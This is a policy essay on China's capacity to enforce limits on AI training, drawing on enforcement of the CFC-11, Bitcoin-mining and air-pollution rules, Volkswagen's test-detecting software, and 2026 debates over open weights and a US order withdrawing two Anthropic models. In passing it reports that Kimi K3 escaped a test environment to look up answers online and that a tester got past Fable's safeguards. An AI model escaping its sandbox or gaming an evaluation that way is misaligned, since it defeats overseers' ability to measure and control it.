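Beijing can take over a case itself, as it did with Ant, Didi and Manus. Whatever protection local governments or state investors could offer did not save them. Wu notes that Beijing has also tightened its general control over how local governments carry out national technology programmes, because their discretion had often led to protectionism.

Protection from a local government is therefore most useful to a company when Beijing is focused on other matters or when the violation is secret, unlike those three companies' deals.

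Beijing should find it easier to supervise large training sites, and the few companies that need them, than thousands of small developers, but much depends on who owns the site. According to Wu, most Chinese data centres belong to local governments, were built by state telecoms companies such as China Telecom and China Mobile, or are run by large platforms such as Alibaba and Tencent. The central government owns the two telecoms companies and could demand usage records from them without going through a city government.

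A city-owned site would be harder to supervise. Local governments build data centres partly because private finance for them is scarce and Chinese banks prefer lending to the state. At the rental price assumed above, a city with 10,000 chips would take in 3.6 million yuan a day if all were in use. A compute cap that left half of them idle would cost the city more than 650 million yuan a year while it still had loans to repay. Few app developers bring in that much, so the city would probably protect its data centre more strongly than it would any developer.

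Beijing could bypass city governments by putting inspectors on the central payroll, moving them between provinces and having each data centre send its usage records straight to a national office. That office would also need to add up each customer's usage across all sites, because a customer could hide a training run by spreading it over several data centres. This would slow the run, since the chips have to keep exchanging results, but each city would see only a share that looked too small to report.

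## Earlier Chinese bans whose results outsiders could measure

Outsiders have no count of forbidden AI training runs in China, but independent observers could measure compliance with some older Chinese rules. Three of these rules concern a banned industrial gas, Bitcoin mining and the reporting of air pollution. Beijing seems to have wanted compliance with all three, so they mainly test its ability to enforce them.

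### The return of CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas that makes the bubbles in insulating foam and destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty that China joined in 1991, required every country to stop producing it by 2010. From about 2013, unlicensed Chinese factories were making it again and selling it to foam manufacturers.

Scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration noticed that the amount in the air was falling too slowly. Sunlight destroys a nearly constant fraction of the gas each year, about 1 part in 57.5, which lets scientists calculate emissions:

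emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the total

In the mid-2010s the atmosphere held roughly 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11. About 96,000 tonnes broke down each year, but the total fell by less than 30,000 tonnes a year, so annual emissions had to be more than 66,000 tonnes. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) put emissions at 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2016, which was 13,000 tonnes (25%) above the average for 2002 to 2012. Leaks from old foam could explain the earlier level but probably not a rise. Montzka and colleagues warned that changes in air circulation might account for up to half of the increase.

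Researchers also had clues to where the new gas was coming from. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, so the source was probably in the north. In Hawaii, autumn air samples with high levels of CFC-11 had also begun to contain high levels of industrial gases from East Asia.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) narrowed the search by using stations nearer the source, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma (*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*). The wind brings air to these stations from different places on different days. A computer model traces each air sample back over the land it crossed and estimates how much a source of a given size in each area would have added to the reading.

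Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two regions, A and B. On Monday the air gains 0.8 units of CFC-11 for every thousand tonnes that region A emits in a year, and 0.2 for every thousand from region B. On Tuesday the wind turns and the two figures swap. The station measures 6 units above the background level on Monday and 3 on Tuesday:

0.8A + 0.2B = 6

0.2A + 0.8B = 3

The only solution is A = 7 and B = 2, so region A emits 7,000 tonnes a year and region B emits 2,000. The real calculation uses years of readings and many small areas. Since no weather model is perfect, it gives a range instead of an exact answer.

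Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFCs a year in 2014 to 2017 than before global emissions rose, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. The increase came mostly from Shandong, Hebei and neighbouring provinces, and made up at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. Nobody has located the source of the rest, partly because much of Asia, Africa and South America has few monitoring stations.

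### How China responded

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, found some of the buyers within weeks of the first scientific paper. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) presented evidence that 18 companies in ten provinces used CFC-11, which executives described as normal in their industry. Laboratory tests later found the gas in foam samples from companies EIA had investigated.

The companies had little reason to obey the ban. One told EIA that the legal substitute cost 1,000 yuan more per tonne, and Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a "massive crime"* gives the range of fines as 5,000 to 1 million yuan. A company using 1,000 tonnes a year would therefore save 1 million yuan a year by breaking the ban, enough to cover the largest fine even if inspectors were certain to catch it. Another company said that local officials telephoned before inspections and told it to shut its factory.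 Local protection of this kind would defeat a central ban, but the evidence for it here is one anonymous remark.

At a treaty meeting in July 2018, the Chinese delegation praised the scientific paper but called EIA's accusations baseless. Between that meeting and another in November, the environment ministry inspected 1,172 companies, found CFC-11 in products from ten of them, and closed two illegal production sites holding 29.9 tonnes. At the November meeting, according to Yang (2024) in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, China admitted to an "extremely weak" system for monitoring such gases.

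In a second campaign in the summer of 2019, inspectors carried portable detectors. The ministry also offered rewards to informants, wrote standards for testing chemicals and began monitoring a raw material used to make CFC-11. In 2024 the government raised the penalties substantially.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) found in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* that the world's emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes (26%) from 2018 to 2019, returning to about their level before the rise. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60% (±30 percentage points) of the global decline from the 2014–2017 average, and its own emissions were back at or below their earlier level.

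The inspections found very little of the gas. China Daily reported that officials had seized 84 tonnes between 2010 and mid-2018, so they had found illegal production before foreigners published anything. Adding the 29.9 tonnes from the two sites gives about 114 tonnes, or 0.4% of the extra 28,000 tonnes that eastern China emitted from 2014 to 2017. Most producers must have escaped the inspectors or stopped before they arrived. Emissions of two related gases fell one to two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was already declining when the first campaign began. Montzka and his colleagues think increased enforcement after 2017 probably caused the fall in CFC-11 emissions. That seems right overall, but the 2018 and 2019 campaigns may explain only part of the fall.

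Yang explains why officials missed the violation for so long. They closely supervised about 50 licensed producers of ozone-depleting substances, but the new CFC-11 came from small underground sites and went to thousands of small foam makers. Officials did not expect anyone to return to CFC-11, so they lacked the equipment and procedures to look for it. EIA suspected that other rules had created the demand, because stricter building standards in 2012 and the phase-out of the main substitute from 2013 had both raised the substitute's price.

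### The ban on Bitcoin mining

China's June 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for policing computing power. Miners run warehouses of specialised computers that make trillions of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and whoever solves it first earns new coins. To enforce the ban, officials had to find the computers and get their owners to switch them off.

*New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) shows that China's share of world mining had already fallen from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021. Comparing its shares in 2019 and 2022 would therefore exaggerate the ban's effect.

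Anyone can estimate the Bitcoin network's total computing power from the puzzles it solves, without knowing where the computers are. The total fell to 57 exahashes per second (an exahash is a billion billion guesses) on 27 June 2021, and by 21 December it had recovered to 194, almost its level before the ban. Daily estimates are noisy, but the drop was large enough to leave little doubt that most Chinese miners had switched off.

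The evidence on what happened next depends on how the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated miners' locations. Most miners join a pool, which combines its members' computing power and shares the winnings, and the pool can see the internet address each member connects from. Several pools sent the centre their totals by country, and the centre assumed that other miners were spread across countries in the same proportions. The centre's *Methodology* puts the sample at 32% to 38% of world mining.

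A miner in Sichuan who connects through a server in Germany counts as German under this method. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) attributed 3.1% of the world's mining to Germany and 2.0% to Ireland, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country. Miners normally connect through nearby servers, because a delay of a fraction of a second can lose them a reward. After the ban, Chinese miners had a strong reason to use distant servers despite the delay, to hide where they were.

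China's reported share of Bitcoin mining was zero in July and August 2021, then 22.3% in September. Nobody could have built that much hidden capacity in a month. Cambridge's figures also imply that the world total rose by about 16 exahashes per second between August and September while China's rose by 30, so reported mining elsewhere must have fallen by about 14, even though American miners were expanding. Most likely, many of the machines counted as foreign had been in China all along and their owners had stopped connecting through foreign servers, so China's real share probably never reached zero.

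China's share of global Bitcoin mining was 21.1% in January 2022, second only to that of the United States. Cambridge did not publish this figure until May 2022, eleven months after the ban, though CNBC had described a covert Bitcoin mining operation in December 2021. Some miners worked at small, scattered sites and used electricity from outside the public grid.

Cambridge has since stopped tracking miners' locations. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) estimates that China ranked third in the last quarter of 2025, with 14.1% of the global total, or about 145 exahashes per second. Its share had fallen since January 2022, but its computing power had more than tripled, partly because of better machines. The two figures are only roughly comparable because Hashrate Index uses a different method, which combines pool data with sales of machines and use of their software.

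Customs records would be harder to disguise than internet addresses. The International Monetary Fund working paper *What Drives Crypto Mining?* (Komaromi, Grinberg and colleagues, 2026) uses exports of mining machines to estimate mining in countries other than China. The method cannot measure mining in mainland China, because all the major manufacturers are there and machines that stay in the country never appear in export records.

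The ban therefore worked very well for a few weeks and only partly after that. By 2025, miners were taking advantage of cheap power and a data-centre boom in some energy-rich provinces, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials could not find these miners or no longer cared much about them. The answer matters for judging China's capacity to enforce a ban, but a treaty partner would see the same violation either way.

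A criminal case shows how long a very large site can go unreported. In 2023 a Chinese court sentenced Xiao Yi, the former Party secretary of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. Between 2017 and 2021 he helped a company run more than 160,000 mining machines, which used about a tenth of the city's electricity. He also got officials to falsify statistics to hide the mining. Most of this happened before the national ban, but Beijing was already discouraging mining.

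### Automatic air-pollution monitors

The pollution case concerns false reports by local officials. In the 2000s, city environmental bureaus collected air-quality readings and sent them to the central government, which judged city leaders partly by the results. The US embassy in Beijing began publishing readings from its roof in 2008, and they often looked much worse than the official ones. Economists later noticed that many cities reported suspiciously large numbers of days just below the pollution limit for a "blue sky" day.

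From 2012 the central government installed monitors that sent their readings straight to Beijing. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu (2022) made 654 comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after cities switched monitors. Pollution changes with the weather, but switching monitors should not make it jump that day. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of small particles, rose by 35% at once and stayed higher. Satellite readings showed no matching jump, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier.

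If a monitor reports 135 units after the switch and the old system would have reported 100, the old system left out about a quarter of the pollution. Some of the difference may come from better instruments, since the equipment and the reporting changed at the same time. A gap that large still suggests that many cities had been reporting false figures for years.

Beijing's remedy worked fairly well because it removed the people who could alter the numbers. Some officials then interfered with the monitors instead. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an blocked the air intakes of two stations with cotton, and a court convicted them the following year. Pollution fell by about 40% between 2013 and 2020, according to satellite-based estimates. The leadership wanted cleaner air, and it now had numbers it could use to press the cities.

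### The Volkswagen comparison

Democracies have missed large violations too. From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The company eventually admitted installing the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

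Regulators learned of this through outside research. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the cars' emissions on the road, and the engineers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a recall. California's regulator tested the repaired cars, found that they still polluted too much, and held up approval of the next year's models. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015. It agreed to pay up to $14.7 billion in the main American settlement and another $4.3 billion in penalties. Two of its employees went to prison in the United States.

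Europe handled the problem worse. Researchers there had found by 2011 that diesel cars polluted much more on the road than in the laboratory, but national authorities failed to investigate the difference. The German state of Lower Saxony holds 20% of Volkswagen's votes and has seats on its supervisory board, so a democratic government was protecting an industry in which it owned a stake.

| Case | Violation began | First outside evidence | Who found it | What followed |
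|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | About 2013 | May 2018 | Atmospheric scientists, then EIA | Emissions back to their earlier level in 2019 |
| Bitcoin mining | June 2021 or soon after | December 2021 | Journalists, then Cambridge | About a fifth of world mining in January 2022, 14% in late 2025 |
| Pollution reports | 2000s | 2008 | US embassy, then economists | Reported PM10 up 35% after automation |
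| Volkswagen | 2008 | May 2014 | University engineers | Confession in 2015, then fines and recalls |

China compares well on speed. Outsiders took about five years to expose its CFC-11 emissions and almost six to expose Volkswagen's cheating. The Chinese emissions were back to normal by the end of the year after their exposure, while many of the Volkswagens stayed on the road for years.

The American authorities did much better at establishing who was responsible. They identified the company, the software, the number of cars and several of the people involved, and published the evidence. For CFC-11, nobody has publicly said who made most of the gas. A treaty partner would want that information, because unidentified producers can start again. Yang notes that new questions arose after 2022 about Chinese emissions of another gas, HFC-23.

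Four cases can't establish which system is more reliable. They include only violations that somebody detected, and neither country has a record of the rest.

### What carries over to AI

A large training site is much easier to notice than a small foam factory. Ten thousand H100 chips draw more than 12 megawatts, and the building also needs cooling and a substantial grid connection. But Xiao's mine was also conspicuous, and the officials who could see it in the electricity figures were hiding it. A site's size helps Beijing detect it only if someone who notices it has a reason to report it.

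A small site could also break the draft treaty's cap. It would take 160 chips about ten weeks, and they would fit into 20 servers and draw about 200 kilowatts, roughly as much as a large supermarket. Officials would have as much trouble finding such a site as they had finding the foam makers.

Advanced chips are much harder to make than CFC-11, which helps enforcement. A small workshop could make the gas from common chemicals, but a secret factory could not make an H100. Officials who knew where the chips went would have a list of places to inspect. Scattering the chips would also slow a training run, whereas Bitcoin miners could scatter their machines without slowing them down because each machine works independently.

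The mining ban's effects abroad were more discouraging. The American share of world mining rose from 16.8% in April 2021 to 37.8% in January 2022, and Kazakhstan's share more than doubled in the months around the ban. Within six months, the network as a whole had almost recovered. The miners had to ship their machines or buy new ones, but an AI company can rent chips in another country without moving anything. China would need the host countries' help to enforce a compute cap on those chips. Mining machines can't train language models, but the buildings and grid connections at mining sites can serve AI chips, and Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) describes a wave of investment moving from Bitcoin mining to AI.

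Outsiders could measure violations of the older bans because the violations left traces that China did not control. CFC-11 drifted to Korea and Hawaii, and anyone can estimate the Bitcoin network's total computing power from its public ledger. A training run releases no distinctive gas and appears in no public ledger. Even with a trace to follow, the CFC-11 violations took about five years to detect, far longer than a forbidden training run would need to last.

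The pollution monitors are the most useful model for a remedy. Under a similar system, data centres would report their usage straight to a national office through automatic meters that nobody on site could edit. A company might still bypass the meter, much as the Xi'an officials blocked the air intakes, or describe a training run as ordinary customer traffic. Inspectors would need to make surprise visits and compare the meter readings with the grid's records. Foreign governments would learn nothing from this unless Beijing gave them the readings and a way to check them.

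## National champions and the state's conflict of interest

Beijing seems to have wanted companies to obey its rules on CFC-11, Bitcoin mining and air pollution. With AI, the leadership itself may prefer not to enforce a rule, because the companies it would have to stop include its national champions, which it supports for economic or strategic reasons. Better inspectors and automatic meters would not help if the people who received their reports did not want to act.

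### Zhang's argument

Zhang argues that the Chinese state is not firmly committed to strict AI regulation because it is so deeply involved in the industry. Besides writing the rules, it plans the industry's growth, and it launched at least ten initiatives to promote AI between 2015 and 2018. It also invests in AI companies through public funds. It supplied facial-recognition companies with the government data they needed, then bought their systems for policing, transport and finance. A strict rule could therefore lower the value of the state's investments and delay its own projects.

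The purely financial conflict is probably small for the central leadership. If a state fund owned 15% of a developer worth 300 billion yuan, an order that halved the developer's value would cost the fund 22.5 billion yuan. That loss is less than 0.1% of what Chinese governments spend in a year, although it could end the career of the official who manages the fund.

Growth and rivalry with the United States matter more to China's leadership than strict regulation of AI firms. Zhang notes that American chip restrictions had intensified the rivalry and that the economy had been slumping since early 2023. AI's harms, such as job losses and discrimination, had not yet threatened political stability. These conditions can change, so the argument explains the leniency of 2024 better than it predicts future leniency.

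### From lenience to crackdown and back

Zhang describes early lenience towards technology companies, then the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, then a return to lenience. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, present these changes as a cycle in which Chinese leaders loosen the rules to help companies grow when they think the country is behind in technology, and tighten control when they feel strong.

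| Period | How leaders saw China's AI | Economic growth | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | About 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States, or ahead in some areas | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown and first algorithm rules |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Softer rules |
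| From early 2025 | Near the frontier, after DeepSeek | Weak | More controls, direction uncertain |

The April 2023 draft of China's generative AI measures required developers to guarantee that all their training data and output were true and accurate, which was effectively impossible. Chinese researchers published proposals for softening the draft, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version three months later adopted many of the suggestions.

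Singer and Sheehan's own figures do not fully support their claim that economic growth and technological confidence moved together until 2025. Growth was healthy in the first period, when there were few rules, and the authorities halted Ant's listing in a year when the economy grew by only 2.3%. Technological confidence explains the three completed periods better than growth does, but three periods are too few to establish a cycle.

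Since Zhang wrote in 2024, China has added binding rules on labelling, ethics reviews and AI companions, and has raised cybersecurity fines. The authorities have also tightened control over DeepSeek. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that officials in Zhejiang province screened the company's potential investors and that some of its employees handed in their passports.

This growth in regulation counts against the idea that a state so involved in AI will always be lenient, and it fits the expectation that a state tightens control as it becomes more confident. It is less of a problem for Zhang's main point, because Zhang had already described a regime that is strict about information and friendly to industry in most other respects. A label or an ethics committee is a small burden for a leading developer, and the limits on DeepSeek's staff protect a valuable asset. None of the new rules limits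 how powerful a model a company may train.

### What the champions receive

Regulators in Brussels and Beijing face different incentives. Ma's *Regulation in pursuit of artificial intelligence (AI) sovereignty* (2024) points out that the dominant AI companies in Europe are American, so strict European rules fall mostly on foreign firms. In China, the dominant AI companies are domestic, and central regulators try not to hurt them with compliance costs.

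The state supports these companies with money, orders and protection from competitors. Its chip investment fund, which had earlier financed the chipmaker SMIC, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for a third round in May 2024. Zhipu received more than 1 billion yuan in March 2025 from investors that included funds owned by the city of Hangzhou, one of several cities backing AI companies. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model. Its valuation depends on its reputation as a national champion and on the expectation that the state will keep it going.

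The state has also helped chip designers raise private money. The Shanghai exchange's listing committee approved Moore Threads, which designs AI chips, 88 days after accepting its application, and the company raised 8 billion yuan in December 2025. In November 2025, Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, which guarantees sales for companies such as Huawei and Cambricon.

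China's AI developers also have a protected home market. In February 2023 the authorities stopped Tencent and Ant from offering ChatGPT on their platforms, and that summer Apple removed more than a hundred similar apps from its Chinese store. State-owned companies and local governments, many of them in debt, rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models after early 2025.

State support gives officials a reason to protect a company, but they can also threaten to withdraw it. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the year to early 2025, so public money became harder to replace. A developer that needs the state's chips, customers and capital would have a lot to lose by defying a direct order. But the leadership might not give that order to a company it was counting on to compete with OpenAI. The US government, which also depends on its AI companies, could face a similar choice.

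### Why Beijing likes open weights

Open-weight models are the hardest case, because publishing a model's weights helps China's industrial strategy but permanently reduces the state's control over the model. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) attributes Beijing's support for publication largely to a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States.

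Publishing model weights makes up for some of that shortage, because developers around the world improve the models for free. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to a model once they have its weights. Government agencies, banks and the army can run the model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut them off.

China also gains diplomatically from its AI firms. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, and 29 countries became founding members of a new Shanghai-based AI cooperation organisation that July. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's bid to lead AI governance would have little traction without its impressive models.

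Once a model's weights are published, officials cannot recall them or see who is using them. A Zhipu engineer told Cheung and Wang that this makes little difference because most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China.

The engineer is probably right about individuals. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An H200 chip has 0.141 terabytes of memory, so holding the model takes 20 chips, or three eight-chip servers. At the unofficial mainland prices of October 2026, the servers would cost about 18 million yuan. A well-funded criminal group could afford to buy or rent them, and would need fewer if it compressed the model.

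### The 2026 debate over restricting releases

Chinese scholars proposed several limits on publishing AI technology in 2026. At a court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers would only need to file ordinary open-source technology with regulators. The most advanced technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and technology central to national security would mostly stay unpublished. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban the publication of any model that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or find flaws in computer systems.

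*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) reported in July, citing unnamed sources, that the authorities had discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, along with tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. One worry was the threat to China's security from American models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can find and exploit software flaws by itself. Mark Witzke, a researcher quoted in *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026), thought Beijing might decide that Chinese models with similar abilities were too dangerous to publish.

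Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Between those dates, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should both encourage open source and improve safeguards against loss of control. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could certainly stop such releases but has not decided which ones to allow.

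Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a ban on publishing models, because online identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to organise against the Party. A ban might follow if a cyberattack were traced to a Chinese model, or if someone showed that a model could help create a new pathogen. Even then, officials could require developers to filter their training data instead. They may also expect American companies, whose models are about six months ahead, to encounter any unusual danger first. That would give Beijing time to block a Chinese release if the danger became visible within those six months and the Americans disclosed it.

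The government moved closer to formal controls in October with a draft list of export restrictions that added 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would, for example, ban exports of large models trained on sensitive national data. While the list remains a draft, companies must register certain exports in advance, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) explains. The restrictions would not apply to foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or an API, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

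DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release within a week. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster said AI companies could carry on selling as usual, according to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. MiniMax told the Hong Kong exchange that its registration also covers models it has yet to release, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026).

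Registration gives the commerce ministry a chance to stop a company from publishing model weights, which the 2023 measures do not clearly provide. Scrutiny looks light so far, since the ministry registered two leading developers within days and it is unclear whether anyone tested their models for dangerous abilities. The draft restricts what leaves China, so a company could still train a dangerous model and use it there.

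### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot limited the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning exercises. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

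*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the cuts to its hacking skills and 33.3% for the older Kimi K3. The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and the company still published a model much better at hacking than the one it replaced. Someone who downloads the weights could also train the model further on hacking material.

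Neither AsiaOne nor Constantin reports any official demand for the cuts. The timing is consistent with one, because a week earlier Beijing had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find vulnerabilities. Moonshot may have been anticipating those rules. It also had reasons to reassure foreigners. In July the White House had accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August Kimi K3 attracted scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up the answers online.

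Moonshot reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test, so officials do not seem to have imposed a common limit. But an order given by telephone to Moonshot alone would probably leave no public trace. The cuts look voluntary on the available evidence, so they are better evidence of how one company judges the risk than of how the state enforces limits.

### What evading American chip controls shows

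Critics of Chinese enforcement sometimes point out that Chinese companies have repeatedly evaded American limits on advanced chips, some by buying smuggled ones. The *Financial Times* estimated that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia processors reached China in three months of 2025.

Other companies rented chips abroad, which was often legal. The *Wall Street Journal* described four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in March 2025, each carrying 15 hard drives of data. They used the data to train a model at a data centre where their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips. In November 2026 Washington restricted such rentals too. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the new rules and American companies' efforts to stop rivals from training on their models' output were delaying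 releases such as Zhipu's GLM-5.5.

Evasion of American export controls is poor evidence of how well Beijing can enforce its own rules. Beijing opposes these controls because they aim to hold back its industry, and it has not asked its officials to enforce them. Smuggling that breaks China's own import limits is better evidence, although Beijing has changed those limits so often that no one can be sure how hard it was trying to enforce them.

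The evasion shows that the companies and their suppliers will go to great trouble to get computing power, and the smugglers already have routes, buyers and false paperwork. If Beijing agreed to a compute cap, it would have to act against a trade that now helps its own companies.

### The leadership's own fear of losing control

Supporters of the strong claim can reply that the leadership has its own reason to limit AI, since a party that has spent decades preventing any rival centre of power is unlikely to welcome a system it could not control. Xi told the Politburo in 2025 that AI could bring unprecedented risks, and his 2026 speech explicitly mentioned loss of control. Ma describes the CAC as a Party institution that can sacrifice short-term economic gains to protect the Party's political interests. In 2021 Beijing destroyed most of the for-profit tutoring industry, worth tens of billions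 of dollars, with little hesitation.

Zhang partly accepts this reply, agreeing that the Chinese government would probably respond decisively to a clear and present AI risk because failing to do so would damage its legitimacy. But many of the gravest risks remain uncertain, and the harm might be irreversible by the time the leadership could see it clearly. Enforcing a compute cap, for example, means stopping a training run before anyone knows what the model can do.

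"Control" has more than one meaning in Chinese politics. A leader who warns about losing it may fear that AI will escape human command, that China depends on foreign technology, or that citizens will read material the state disapproves of. Only the first fear supports a cap on training, and the second is a reason to train larger models.

State ownership could make companies easier for the government to control. A state shareholder with enough votes can replace managers and demand internal records, and no private owner stands to lose a fortune. But ownership did not make China's state oil companies obey pollution rules. In 2013 the environment ministry stopped approving new refinery projects by the two largest because they had missed their pollution targets. The ministry was able to act, but it was punishing companies that the state owned. If officials punished DeepSeek, they would have to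 explain why they were damaging a company that the state had promoted as proof of China's success.

If a treaty required American companies to stop as well, China would lose no ground by stopping, and a country with 5% of its rival's computing power might gain from an equal cap on both. But the treaty would also make cheating more rewarding, since a single secret project could overtake a rival that had stopped. To comply, China's leadership would have to fear losing control more than it wanted to get ahead.

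### Evidence that would separate the two views

Strict enforcement at a time of confidence would be weak evidence that Beijing fears AI, because the cycle would also produce it. Stronger evidence would be Beijing holding back a national champion while the economy was weak and Chinese models were falling behind. Refusing to let DeepSeek publish a model because of the model's abilities would be a good example, especially if officials also restricted its use inside China. An export restriction alone could be an attempt to keep valuable technology from foreigners.

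As a rough illustration, an observer might start out thinking the two views equally likely, and put the chance of such a refusal within a year at 50% if fear of AI guides the leadership but only 10% if the champions' success comes first. A refusal would then raise the probability of the fear view to about 83%, while a year without one would lower it only to about 36%. Seeing no refusal would be even weaker evidence if officials could refuse privately, so the commerce ministry would have to publish its refusals and reasons for outsiders to learn much from the register.

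The planned AI law could provide evidence sooner. If Zhang is right, it will set out broad principles and include generous exemptions for research and internal use. Leaders who feared their own companies' models would instead want binding limits on dangerous abilities, reports before large training runs, and penalties large enough to hurt a national champion. Once the law is in force, researchers could compare how officials treat state-backed and private developers that break the same rule.

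## How democracies police AI firms

The American government also depends on its leading AI companies, but in June 2026 it made one of them withdraw its two most powerful models within hours. It had to improvise with export law because no federal statute required companies to submit such models for testing. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, sets out detailed duties and large fines, but the power to fine developers of general-purpose models dates only from August 2026.

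### The June withdrawal

A Commerce Department order that reached Anthropic on 12 June required a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the effect a "global kill switch" because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.

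The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. These letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that normally comes before a federal rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, officials had often used them to stop chip sales to China, but never this broadly. Anyone who wilfully breaks American export controls can go to prison for up to 20 years, which also gives companies a strong reason to obey.

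The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards and Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor weaknesses, which other public models shared. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries would use the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports.

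After two weeks the department let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. In return, Anthropic promised to work with the government on release protocols, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The remaining controls ended on 30 June, and both models returned the next day.

The withdrawal shows that a democracy can also stop a model quickly. Washington acted three days after the launch, whereas Beijing's order against the Manus purchase came four months after that deal closed. But the American order restricted who could use two finished models that ran on computers Anthropic controlled. It did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using them or training the next model, and it would have achieved little if the company had already published the weights.

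### Doubts about the legal basis

Export law plainly covers sending controlled technology abroad. It also treats the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The dispute is over whether using a chatbot counts as a release, since the user gets answers but never sees the model's weights or code.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that giving foreigners access to a chatbot probably does not count as an export. The department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the controls. The government's best reply is that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. But engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the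 version that runs on a computer, and the rules do not treat giving a foreigner that version inside the United States as an export. The possibility of distillation is therefore a weak basis for treating chatbot access as one.

The letter also cited a rule on military-intelligence users from a limited set of countries, although the order covered foreign nationals from every country. Rozenshtein finds the legal authority plausible but points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which existing law had not traditionally covered.

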